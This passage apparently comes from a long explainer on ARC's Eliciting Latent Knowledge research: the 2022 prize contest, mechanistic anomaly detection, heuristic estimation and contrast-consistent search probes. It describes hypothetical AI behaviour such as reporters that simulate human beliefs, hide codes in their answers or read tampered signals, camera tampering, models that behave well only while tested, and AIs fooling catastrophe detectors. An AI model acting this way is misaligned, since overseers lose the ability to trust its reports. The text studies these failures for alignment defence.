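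At the end of 2021, ARC had clear counterexamples to some penalties and doubtful ones to others. Its researchers had at first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that favours the translator. Several of their techniques now seemed to handle the simplest form of that problem, and they no longer knew whether one fundamental difficulty remained or only a series of technical ones.

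The researchers' favorite idea was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's internal variables are, whereas a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. A penalty could target the simulator's kind of consistency if someone could define precisely what counts as a reason.

They also said that if they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, then treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. This needs only one reporter to detect each problem, but it fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms.

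### A prize for new counterexamples

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's role. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that defeated every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if the breaker could defeat the method with a new one. ARC would pay $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

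Entrants had to cope with nine unfavourable conditions. For example, the translator could be arbitrarily long and slow while the human simulator was short and fast. The predictor could be vast but have a short description, and it could compute what people would believe before it computed the truth. Entrants could also argue that some of these conditions were impossible or contradicted each other.

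The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC described the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of the entries, and the counterexamples to them.

**Sensitivity to the world.** Unlike a simulator, a translator can give different answers in cases with identical footage, so some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or change more when the predictor's internal state changes. A bad reporter can earn this reward by *randomizing*, which means using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage, then answering as if that story were true. Its answers vary but give no information about the diamond. Entries of this kind received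 at most an honorable mention because they failed under ARC's existing assumption of a short, fast simulator.

**Usefulness to another AI.** Many entrants proposed training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations. Trainers would reward the reporter when the second AI did well, since random answers should not help it.

The reporter could still succeed by hiding a code in its answers. It might switch between "the diamond is safe" and "the gem is secure" depending on some number inside the predictor, and the second AI could learn what each wording meant. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring different answers to agree. ARC replied that a reporter could put the code into facts the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Trainers can avoid questions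 about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage leaves a lot undetermined, including whether any tampering took place. The answer to the question the owner cares about could therefore become part of the code. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently in general. It treated the possibility as a new pessimistic assumption, so the better proposals in this family won prizes.

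**Continuity.** Sam Marks, the only winner ARC listed in this family, proposed penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the translator gives nearly the same answer for both, while the simulator reports a missing diamond on the first nine attempts and a safe one on the tenth.

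To apply the penalty, trainers need to measure how much the world has changed. The natural way is to compare the predictor's activations, but a small change in activations can correspond to a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. The translator's answer then has to change abruptly, so the penalty may favour the simulator. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

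**Causal interventions.** Abram Demski's proposal tests whether a reporter reads the parts of the predictor that really represent the answer. The procedure is:

1. Ask a question and choose a different answer from the one the reporter gave.
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. Rerun everything in the predictor that depends on the changed activations.
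4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a human judge whether its answers make sense together.

If the reporter reads the predictor's representation of the diamond, changing that representation should have the effects a human expects. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses one fixed part of the computation as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human who sees the footage. When someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a human reasoning about that supposition. The smallest change that produces a new answer is then a change to the signal, and all the later answers sound sensible even though the predictor's representation of the diamond hasn't changed.

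Three other winners or teams proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. If the first reporter is honest, each later one might need only a small update to stay honest. ARC noted that this resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers. The approach would fail if a predictor acquired a completely new way of making predictions, even one with little influence at first. The honest reporter would then need a whole new set of translation rules at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler.

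### Convergence and its causes

ARC found several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to it in the entries. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". Its list of winners supports this, since 16 of the 28 different people or teams on it won with proposals from the family that makes the reporter useful to another AI.

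That could mean people were running out of ideas. ARC had written in the rules that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible methods. If most of the almost 200 proposals used familiar ideas, perhaps the space was smaller than ARC thought.

The contest was not a good test of this, however. All the entrants started from the same report, with the same examples of moves and countermoves. ARC told them in the rules that better data would probably not be enough and that it was most interested in penalties on a model's internal structure. They had about six weeks and could win by forcing a single new counterexample, which rewarded adjusting a known method more than developing a different one. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

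Entrants also influenced each other. David Dalrymple won a retroactive prize for an earlier proposal. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of the proposal without reading a comment by Scott Viteri, and he suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the prize money.

In the first round, ARC judged 30 proposals submitted before 14 January and awarded $70,000 for them. These were about 15 per cent of all proposals but earned about a quarter of the prize money, which is a little more evidence that good ideas did not increase in proportion to the number of entries. However, the early entrants may have been better prepared, and ARC acknowledged that its standards differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

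Many of the counterexamples to the entries assume that a human simulator can be much shorter and faster than a translator. If so, a simulator can add a random choice, a hidden code or a check on the predictor and still be shorter and faster than the translator. Similar penalties will probably fail in the same way. Worst-case ELK needs a method that selects the honest reporter even when it is longer and slower, or an argument that this situation can't arise. By this measure, the search lacked one particular idea, despite many proposals.

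For average-case ELK, whether the assumption holds is an empirical question about real networks, which a contest on paper could not answer. A dispute over one counterexample illustrates this. Some entrants wanted to penalize any reporter that trainers could easily adapt to predict human behaviour, because a human simulator already contains most of what it needs to make those predictions. ARC replied that training might produce a scrambled simulator, much as cryptographers hope to scramble a program so that it still runs but its code reveals nothing useful.

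In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's results, one entrant objected that known methods of scrambling take far too much computation to be practical. The entrant cited a paper estimating that scrambling a circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. The reply was that scrambling increases the computation by only a fixed factor, while the breaker can make the gap between translator and simulator as large as necessary. The entrant accepted this for the contest but still expected that, in practice, one network could learn to read what another had learned to write. Nobody in the exchange proposed testing this by training two networks.

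The same comments show how much depended on ARC's judgement. The entrant said that ARC had put another of their proposals in the wrong family and that the counterexample did not apply. The person replying for ARC agreed that they might have misunderstood the proposal, then sketched a different counterexample, which they thought would work but called "not yet a formal description". Some misreadings are likely in a contest with 197 entries, but a misread entry could seem less original than it was.

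The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest on two narrow mathematical problems about filling in missing entries of a matrix, a grid of numbers. *Matrix completion prize results* reports useful submissions but no complete solution. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple answer. The ELK contest supports a similar conclusion, because its many entrants would have had a fair chance of finding an easy fix if one existed. It is much weaker evidence about what a few people could find in several years, or what someone who had never read ARC's report might try.

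### The forecasts for 2022

In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at about 50 per cent. He gave a 25 per cent chance that, within a year, ARC would make major progress that changed its picture of the problem. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

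After about nine months of work on ELK, Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, wrote in the comments on the prize results that he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by some simple trick, but had not found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps one in three and considered ARC on track for its end-of-year hope. His figure is lower than Christiano's, but a difference between two people's forecasts doesn't show that anyone had become more pessimistic.

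By the end of 2022, ARC had not announced a method that survived every counterexample, or a single hard case that explained why every method fails. It understood the failures much better, and its interest in reasons for consistency had led it to change direction and look for formal explanations of what networks do. That could count as the changed picture to which Christiano had given a 25 per cent chance. It is harder to judge whether the hope of significant progress was met, because ARC never said how much progress would be significant.

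## What has ARC's theory become since 2022?

ARC's researchers ended their report by asking why an honest reporter's answers are consistent. During 2022 they built a new plan, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, around that kind of question. They would look for the reason behind the predictor's output and check whether that reason still held in a new case, instead of training a reporter to put the predictor's knowledge into words.

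### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano returns to the SmartVault. Trainers collect scenarios in which the camera shows the diamond because it really is there. In all of them, the predictor forecasts a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor's weights must produce this pattern. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays put, while a complex one might simulate light reflecting off atoms that hardly move.

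Suppose an algorithm has found that second explanation. For each new plan whose predicted footage shows a diamond, it checks whether the explanation still applies:

- If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the thief built the fake to match, and the original atoms have gone.
- If a thief tampers with the camera, light from the diamond no longer produces the picture.
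- Even a copy that is perfect down to the last atom fails the check. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances don't shift them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

In each case the algorithm raises an alarm and the owner drops the plan. Christiano suggests that if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason after everything a thief has done, we might as well define the diamond as not stolen.

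This would avoid two of the difficulties that made the earlier methods fail, since nobody would have to label an undetectable swap or find the human concept "diamond" among the predictor's concepts. However, the owner would get only an alarm, not answers to other questions. The training scenarios must also be free of successful tampering, or tampering would become one of the normal reasons.

Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, a mechanistic detector looks for unusual processing, so a strange input that the network handles in the usual way should pass. ARC worked through a small example in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. A glider is a pattern of cells that moves diagonally across the grid. In one set-up, two sensors each report whether a single cell is alive, and in training the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first because one glider has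 travelled between them. In a new case, two separate gliders might hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence, producing the same readings without the usual cause.

Christiano also proposed experiments. In one, researchers train a network to behave normally on clean data and to output large numbers whenever a hidden trigger is present, and a detector has to identify which large outputs the trigger caused. Others have since tried anomaly detectors on quirky models, which are language models fine-tuned to answer wrongly when the prompt contains a certain cue. ARC itself concentrated on theory, because nobody had defined what counts as an explanation. By late 2022 it was spending about a third of its research time on that definition and another third on how to use explanations once it had them. Finding explanations looked even harder. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC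 conceded that its plan would need progress in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally.

### Estimates that can be revised

Because nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights produce steady pictures of diamonds, ARC looked for something weaker than a proof. A *heuristic argument* estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, using assumptions that are reasonable until someone shows why they fail. The most important is the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu about ARC's attempt to formalize such reasoning, which ARC hoped would lead to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

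A single unit of a network is enough to show the idea. Say it has two inputs with weights 3 and 4. It computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and then applies a *ReLU*, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. To get the average output, one integrates z times its probability density over all positive z, which gives

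5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

This takes no samples. The usual approach is to draw random inputs, run the unit on each and average the outputs. The squared output averages 12.5, so the output has variance 12.5 − 3.98 ≈ 8.52 and standard deviation about 2.92. With k samples, the typical error of the estimate is 2.92/√k, or 0.29 with 100 samples and 0.029 with 10,000. Reducing the typical error to 1 per cent of the true average takes about 21,000 samples.

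The calculation for one unit is exact. If we add a second unit with weights −3 and −4, we can estimate the average product of the two outputs. Each output averages about 1.99, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of about 3.98. But once we learn that the second unit's z is always minus the first's, the estimate falls to 0, because at least one of the outputs is always 0. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by new information in this way.

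### Sampling as the opponent

ARC needed a way to tell when such an estimate was good enough. One task it chose was *low probability estimation*. *Low probability estimation in language models* defines this as estimating how often a model's output has a given property when that happens too rarely to show up in ordinary random samples. ARC studied the task on transformers, the type of network behind language models, in what it called its first empirical paper. The paper compared two kinds of method. *Activation extrapolation* fits a simple distribution to the network's activations and extends it to rare cases. *Importance sampling* draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling.

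Importance sampling, which only runs the model on well-chosen inputs, outperformed a method based on ARC's own ideas. In the exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, called this a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one.

ARC then made sampling its benchmark. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, set out the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that ARC believes but has not proved. It holds that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights an explanation no longer than the weights themselves. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator should predict the network's average output and meet three conditions:

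1. It takes about as much time as running the network on k random inputs, for whatever k one chooses.
2. Its expected squared error is no larger than the error from averaging those k outputs. For the single unit above, that is 8.52/k.
3. It works mechanistically, by deduction from the network's structure.

So far, nothing prevents the explanation from containing the answer. Neyman and colleagues therefore give the network an extra input that selects one of many possible questions, and they require good estimates on average over randomly chosen questions, because a short explanation cannot list all the answers.

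The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistically". In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the researcher Mike Winer explains it with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and their scores add up to 80. Sampling divides 80 by 1,000 and estimates 0.08. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the scores balance out and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. It therefore still counts the unchecked scores as adding up to zero, divides 80 by 2³⁰, and estimates about 0.00000007. It never assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. One would want the same caution with an AI that might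 behave well only while people are testing it.

ARC aims only to match sampling because its estimator must also handle networks with no structure to exploit. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Neyman and colleagues imagine an AI whose output is catastrophic only if three independent things are true of it, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three chances with about 3 million samples in total and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas someone who doesn't would need about 10¹⁸ samples. Developers could then train the AI to lower the estimate without waiting for a catastrophe to occur in testing.

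An explanation also has to be findable. Another version of the principle requires an algorithm that runs while a network is trained and builds the explanation alongside it, under the same limits on computing power. Neyman and colleagues would accept doubling the computing power used for training to do this, a looser limit than ARC set in 2021.

### Results on random and trained networks

| Problem | State of ARC's work | Still missing |
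|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random point lies on the chosen side of many random planes | Competes with sampling in theory and in tests (2025) | A solution when a learning algorithm picks the planes |
| Wide networks with random weights | More accurate than sampling in theory and in tests (2026) | Very deep or narrow networks |
| Very wide two-layer network with only the second layer trained | Partial solution on paper (2025) | An efficient way to finish the calculation |
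| Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks | Not explained (2026) | An explanation that meets ARC's own standard |

The main success is with *multilayer perceptrons*, plain networks made of successive layers of units like the one above. In a deep network, each layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, which no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, describes these outputs with a list of summary numbers called cumulants: first means, then variances and covariances, then relations among three or more units at once. The algorithm uses the cumulants of one layer to estimate those of the next until it reaches the output. A longer list gives a better estimate but takes more time. Hilton (2026) reported in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that for wide networks the method beats sampling "without running the model even once".

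In a wide random network, each unit adds up many weakly related numbers, so the total roughly follows a bell curve and the first few cumulants describe it well. Training can arrange the weights so that high-order cumulants matter most, and an algorithm that leaves those out can be badly wrong. For the two-layer network, Neyman and colleagues therefore approximated the network by a polynomial, used its coefficients as the explanation and wrote the quantities they needed as an infinite sum. They had not found an efficient way to compute that sum when the first layer was large but not enormous, and they thought the finished method might be slower than sampling in practice.

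Hilton compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and following a network through training is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. Even the base case is incomplete. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) leaves open whether mechanistic estimates can keep up with sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or as the allowed error shrinks while the width stays fixed. Estimates for trained networks will probably require a record of the training run. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator.

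Still, ARC can now find its mistakes much more easily than it could during the 2022 contest. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Anyone can compare an algorithm's error on such a network with the error from sampling, so judging an entry depends less on whether ARC's researchers understand it. This may make the work easier to hand to AI systems. ARC's theorists have also begun to use experiments routinely. In 2025, while they were still expanding a proof sketch into a full proof, they could already show numerically that their method for random networks competed with sampling.

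### Matolcsi's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi explains why working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) left him sceptical that the full plan would succeed. ARC recommended the criticism to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi worries most about what he calls *empirical regularities*. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" usually comes next in the training text, and nothing inside the network explains it further. So an explanation has to include some facts that are left unexplained. But if "this model behaves well when people ask it to" can be one of those facts, the explanation won't help anyone find out whether the model is deceptive. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could decide which facts can be left unexplained.

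An algorithm with a limited budget also has to choose what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm that is rewarded for finding deeper causes might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that could be producing deception.

Explanations that refer to goals cause another difficulty. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves. Similarly, one can expect the cameras to show a diamond because a competent AI has the goal of making them show one. That explanation works equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so anomaly detection cannot use it to tell the two cases apart.

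Matolcsi also expected false alarms. If a thief attacks with a machine that never appeared in training, and the AI saves the diamond with a new defence, the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason even though it is safe. A detector that raised the alarm whenever something new but harmless happened would be of little use, and nobody has shown how to make one that doesn't. One ARC researcher who replied named false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

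That researcher at first defended the more limited goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments that could be convincingly applied to neural networks, and hoped to leave the problem of empirical regularities for later. After more discussion, they agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid that problem, because any model worth worrying about is trained on real-world data.

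In a 2026 reply, ARC goes much further and now wants to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about the incoming data as given. For example, an estimator should be able to calculate from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen lowers the program's chance of beating a particular opponent, and do so more accurately than someone who plays out a batch of games. The facts taken as given should also be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

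The reply also drops the idea of choosing what to explain. ARC now imagines a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that captures all the structure the network learned. The explanation leaves out details without structure, and the estimator handles as many of those as its running time allows.

These answers are clearer than the ones Matolcsi had in 2025 because they claim more. ARC no longer needs to separate facts that need explaining from those that don't, provided that every learned behaviour has an explanation of manageable size and that a search can find it with compute comparable to training. So far, ARC's estimates have clearly beaten sampling only on random networks, which have learned nothing. The reply partly agrees with Matolcsi about goals. If an AI builds another AI to guard the vault, ARC offers no guarantee that the second one will be trustworthy.

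### What is left of ELK

Winer lists five ingredients in ARC's current plan: good estimators, tools for finding structure as a network learns it, a way to handle real-world data, a definition of the behaviour to aim for, and mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Winer marks MAD "(Optional)", though in 2022 it was the part meant to solve ELK. Winer thinks it would cure deceptive behaviour if it worked, but writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC is postponing most of the work on MAD until it understands why networks perform well.

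Without anomaly detection, the plan relies on a *catastrophe detector*, a program that inspects an AI's output and decides whether it is catastrophic. A good estimator could predict how often the detector would flag an output, even if that happened only once in a trillion cases, but it would not reveal how often the detector would miss a catastrophic one. In the SmartVault, an estimator that predicts what people watching the camera would conclude does the same job as the human simulator, only more efficiently. Neyman and colleagues recognise that a clever AI could fool the detector, and they leave that problem to anomaly detection.

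Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, gives a partial answer in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* (2026). One can ask the estimator what an investigation would find, even if nobody carries it out. The vault's owner could ask how likely experts would be to find something that looked badly wrong if they opened the vault and took everything apart. That probability should rise sharply when the AI starts to tamper, even if the footage looks fine. For a takeover attempt, one could ask what a big investigation would find after people had shut down all the AI systems. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what people want from alignment research, though he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

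If it worked, it would cover a large part of the original problem, including many swaps that a person watching the camera could never detect. It would not cover a swap so good that no investigation would reveal it. Christiano says that to handle such a swap, researchers would have to return to the 2022 question of how to refer to the causes of what people observe as well as to the observations. ARC has given little time to the closely related problem of rewarding an AI for making the world good rather than for making its user think so. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is defining good behaviour, which includes this problem.

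All of this depends on estimators for trained networks, and ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest models in AlgZoo, its collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. Christiano says that explaining them would be "a huge milestone". He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Because the targets are now specific, he thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

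## What did contrast-consistent search find, and what exposed its limits?

While ARC was turning from reporters to explanations, four researchers at UC Berkeley and Peking University tried a much simpler consistency check on existing language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels for which statements are true. The researchers knew ARC's report, but they treated ELK as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress, whereas ARC had posed it as a worst-case problem.

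CCS uses no labels, so it can't learn mistakes from human labels. The procedure is also the same whether or not anyone can answer the questions, so Burns hoped that success on questions with known answers would be some evidence that CCS also works on questions without them.

### How CCS works

CCS relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both "yes" and "no". It has five steps:

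1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*, x⁺ and x⁻. One of them is true, but the method does not use that information.
2. Run both texts through the language model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could simply learn to detect that. To prevent this, subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
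4. Train a linear probe that converts the activations of each text into a number between 0 and 1. The two numbers, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), are meant to be the probabilities that the texts are true.
5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Training in step 4 minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

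confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve that too, so the confidence loss pushes at least one of the probabilities towards 0.

Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25, so the first probe fits the training objective better. The first probe's answer is "yes" because the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85, which is above 0.5.

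A probe that gets every answer backwards can have just as low a loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues described a way to tell the two apart without labels. In their tests, however, they scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

### The results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a short passage. They compared CCS with *zero-shot* answers, which a model gives to a direct question without seeing any examples. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the cut-off until half of the zero-shot answers fell on each side. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

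On the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for zero-shot answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. Across about nine prompts per dataset, its standard deviation was 3.2 points, while that of zero-shot answers was 6.1.

Most of the four-point gain came from one model, T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8 to 71.5 per cent. Without T5, the average gain is less than 2 points, and CCS did about 2 points worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. But beating zero-shot answers was not the main aim. Burns had been unsure whether anyone could sort statements by truth from unlabelled activations, and CCS did so with accuracy well above chance.

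The probes also worked on tasks they weren't trained on. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews, where the two answers are "positive" and "negative", and its accuracy averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, slightly better than when they trained it on each dataset separately. The probe therefore cannot just have learned a quirk of the reviews.

One experiment came closer to ELK. The researchers put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, hoping that the model would continue the pattern and answer wrongly while still "knowing" better. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8 per cent. However, the researchers noticed that models behaved much the same when the added questions were answered *correctly*. The unusual prompt may just have confused UnifiedQA,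 in which case the experiment shows that CCS is robust to confusion, not that it can find the right answer when a model "knows" it but gives a wrong one.

### What Burns did not claim

CCS soon attracted more attention than these results could support, though Burns had been careful about them. Shortly after the paper came out, Burns listed several things it did not show:

- that future models will represent truth in a simple way when humans don't know the answer;
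- that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense;
- that CCS can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say;
- that it can recover knowledge beyond what humans have;
- that it can catch a model that is actively deceiving people;
- that it is reliable enough to use.

The third item is the central difficulty of ELK. The ten datasets could not test it, because people know the answers to the questions in them. Burns suspected that the models of the time represented only something like "what a human would say is true", in which case CCS could not find anything else.

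Burns had a plan for more capable models, which might represent a few features that behave like truth, such as what is actually the case and what people believe. Researchers could use CCS repeatedly to find them all, then use a little extra information to pick the right one. The plan depends on there being only a few such features. Burns and colleagues had expected CCS to work for the same reason, since they thought hardly anything a model represents, apart from truth, would be consistent in this way.

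### Any feature can have zero loss

A year later, a group at Google DeepMind and Google Research challenged that claim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, began with a proof that takes two lines. Choose any yes-or-no feature h of the question, equal to 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

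consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is the lowest possible, and the probe's averaged answer is h itself. For example, h could be 1 if the question begins with "Are" and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Right answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Probe's answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
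| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Are whales fish? | No | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 0 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 1 | No | 0 |

This probe is right half the time, but no probe can have a lower loss. It is perfectly consistent because it never gives both "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question. CCS tests only whether the two answers to one question fit together, not whether the answer about cats fits with the answer about whales.

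A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be made to give any chosen set of answers by replacing both of its outputs with 1 minus their value on every question where it disagrees with those answers. In the cat example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The answer flips from "yes" to "no", but the sum of the two outputs is still 0.1 away from 1.

The theorem needs a small correction to the original confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues made the loss symmetrical by taking the minimum of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With that change, the flipped probe has the same loss as the original probe.

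The paper acknowledges that its theorems only show that the probes exist as mathematical functions. CCS uses a linear probe on a model's activations, and there may be no linear probe that computes a given h. Even if there is one, training might not find it. The theorems show that if CCS finds truth, the reason must lie in the model, the prompt or the training procedure rather than the loss, and only experiments can show what those favour.

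### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues experimented on three models: T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each CCS probe from 50 random starting points. They also tested two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and *k-means* sorts the data into clusters. Both methods used the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair, but not the CCS loss.

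CCS, PCA and k-means, applied to Chinchilla, all accurately classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers then added an irrelevant word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the rest. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level of chance. PCA and k-means now sorted the prompts by the added word. CCS's results were mixed, depending only on the random starting point, and a substantial number of its probes detected the added word with 100 per cent accuracy.

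A probe that simply detected "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same output. To get a low CCS loss while still tracking the word, the probe has to output 1 for "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations contain a direction for the combination of label and word, and the researchers have said they saw one in plots they left out of the paper.

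The right answer also depends on a combination of label and review, since "positive" is true of a good review and "negative" of a bad one. A probe for truth has to detect that combination, so stronger normalisation that removed every such combination would remove the truth feature as well as the banana feature.

Real datasets wouldn't have random words inserted into them, so the next test used a more natural distraction, a stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and included her opinion that the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. All three methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. One mention of the opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5, but the instruction-trained T5 needed several emphatic repetitions.

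In one experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever the text is about a company. Her opinion of the final text is implied but not stated. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, and so did every method on the instruction-trained model.

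This is weaker evidence than it looks. The final line of the prompt gives what "Alice says", and in this story Alice would name the wrong topic, so a probe that predicts her answer could be tracking whether that line is true. The test with the stated opinion has less of this problem, because its prompt has the question "What do you think?" after Alice's view.

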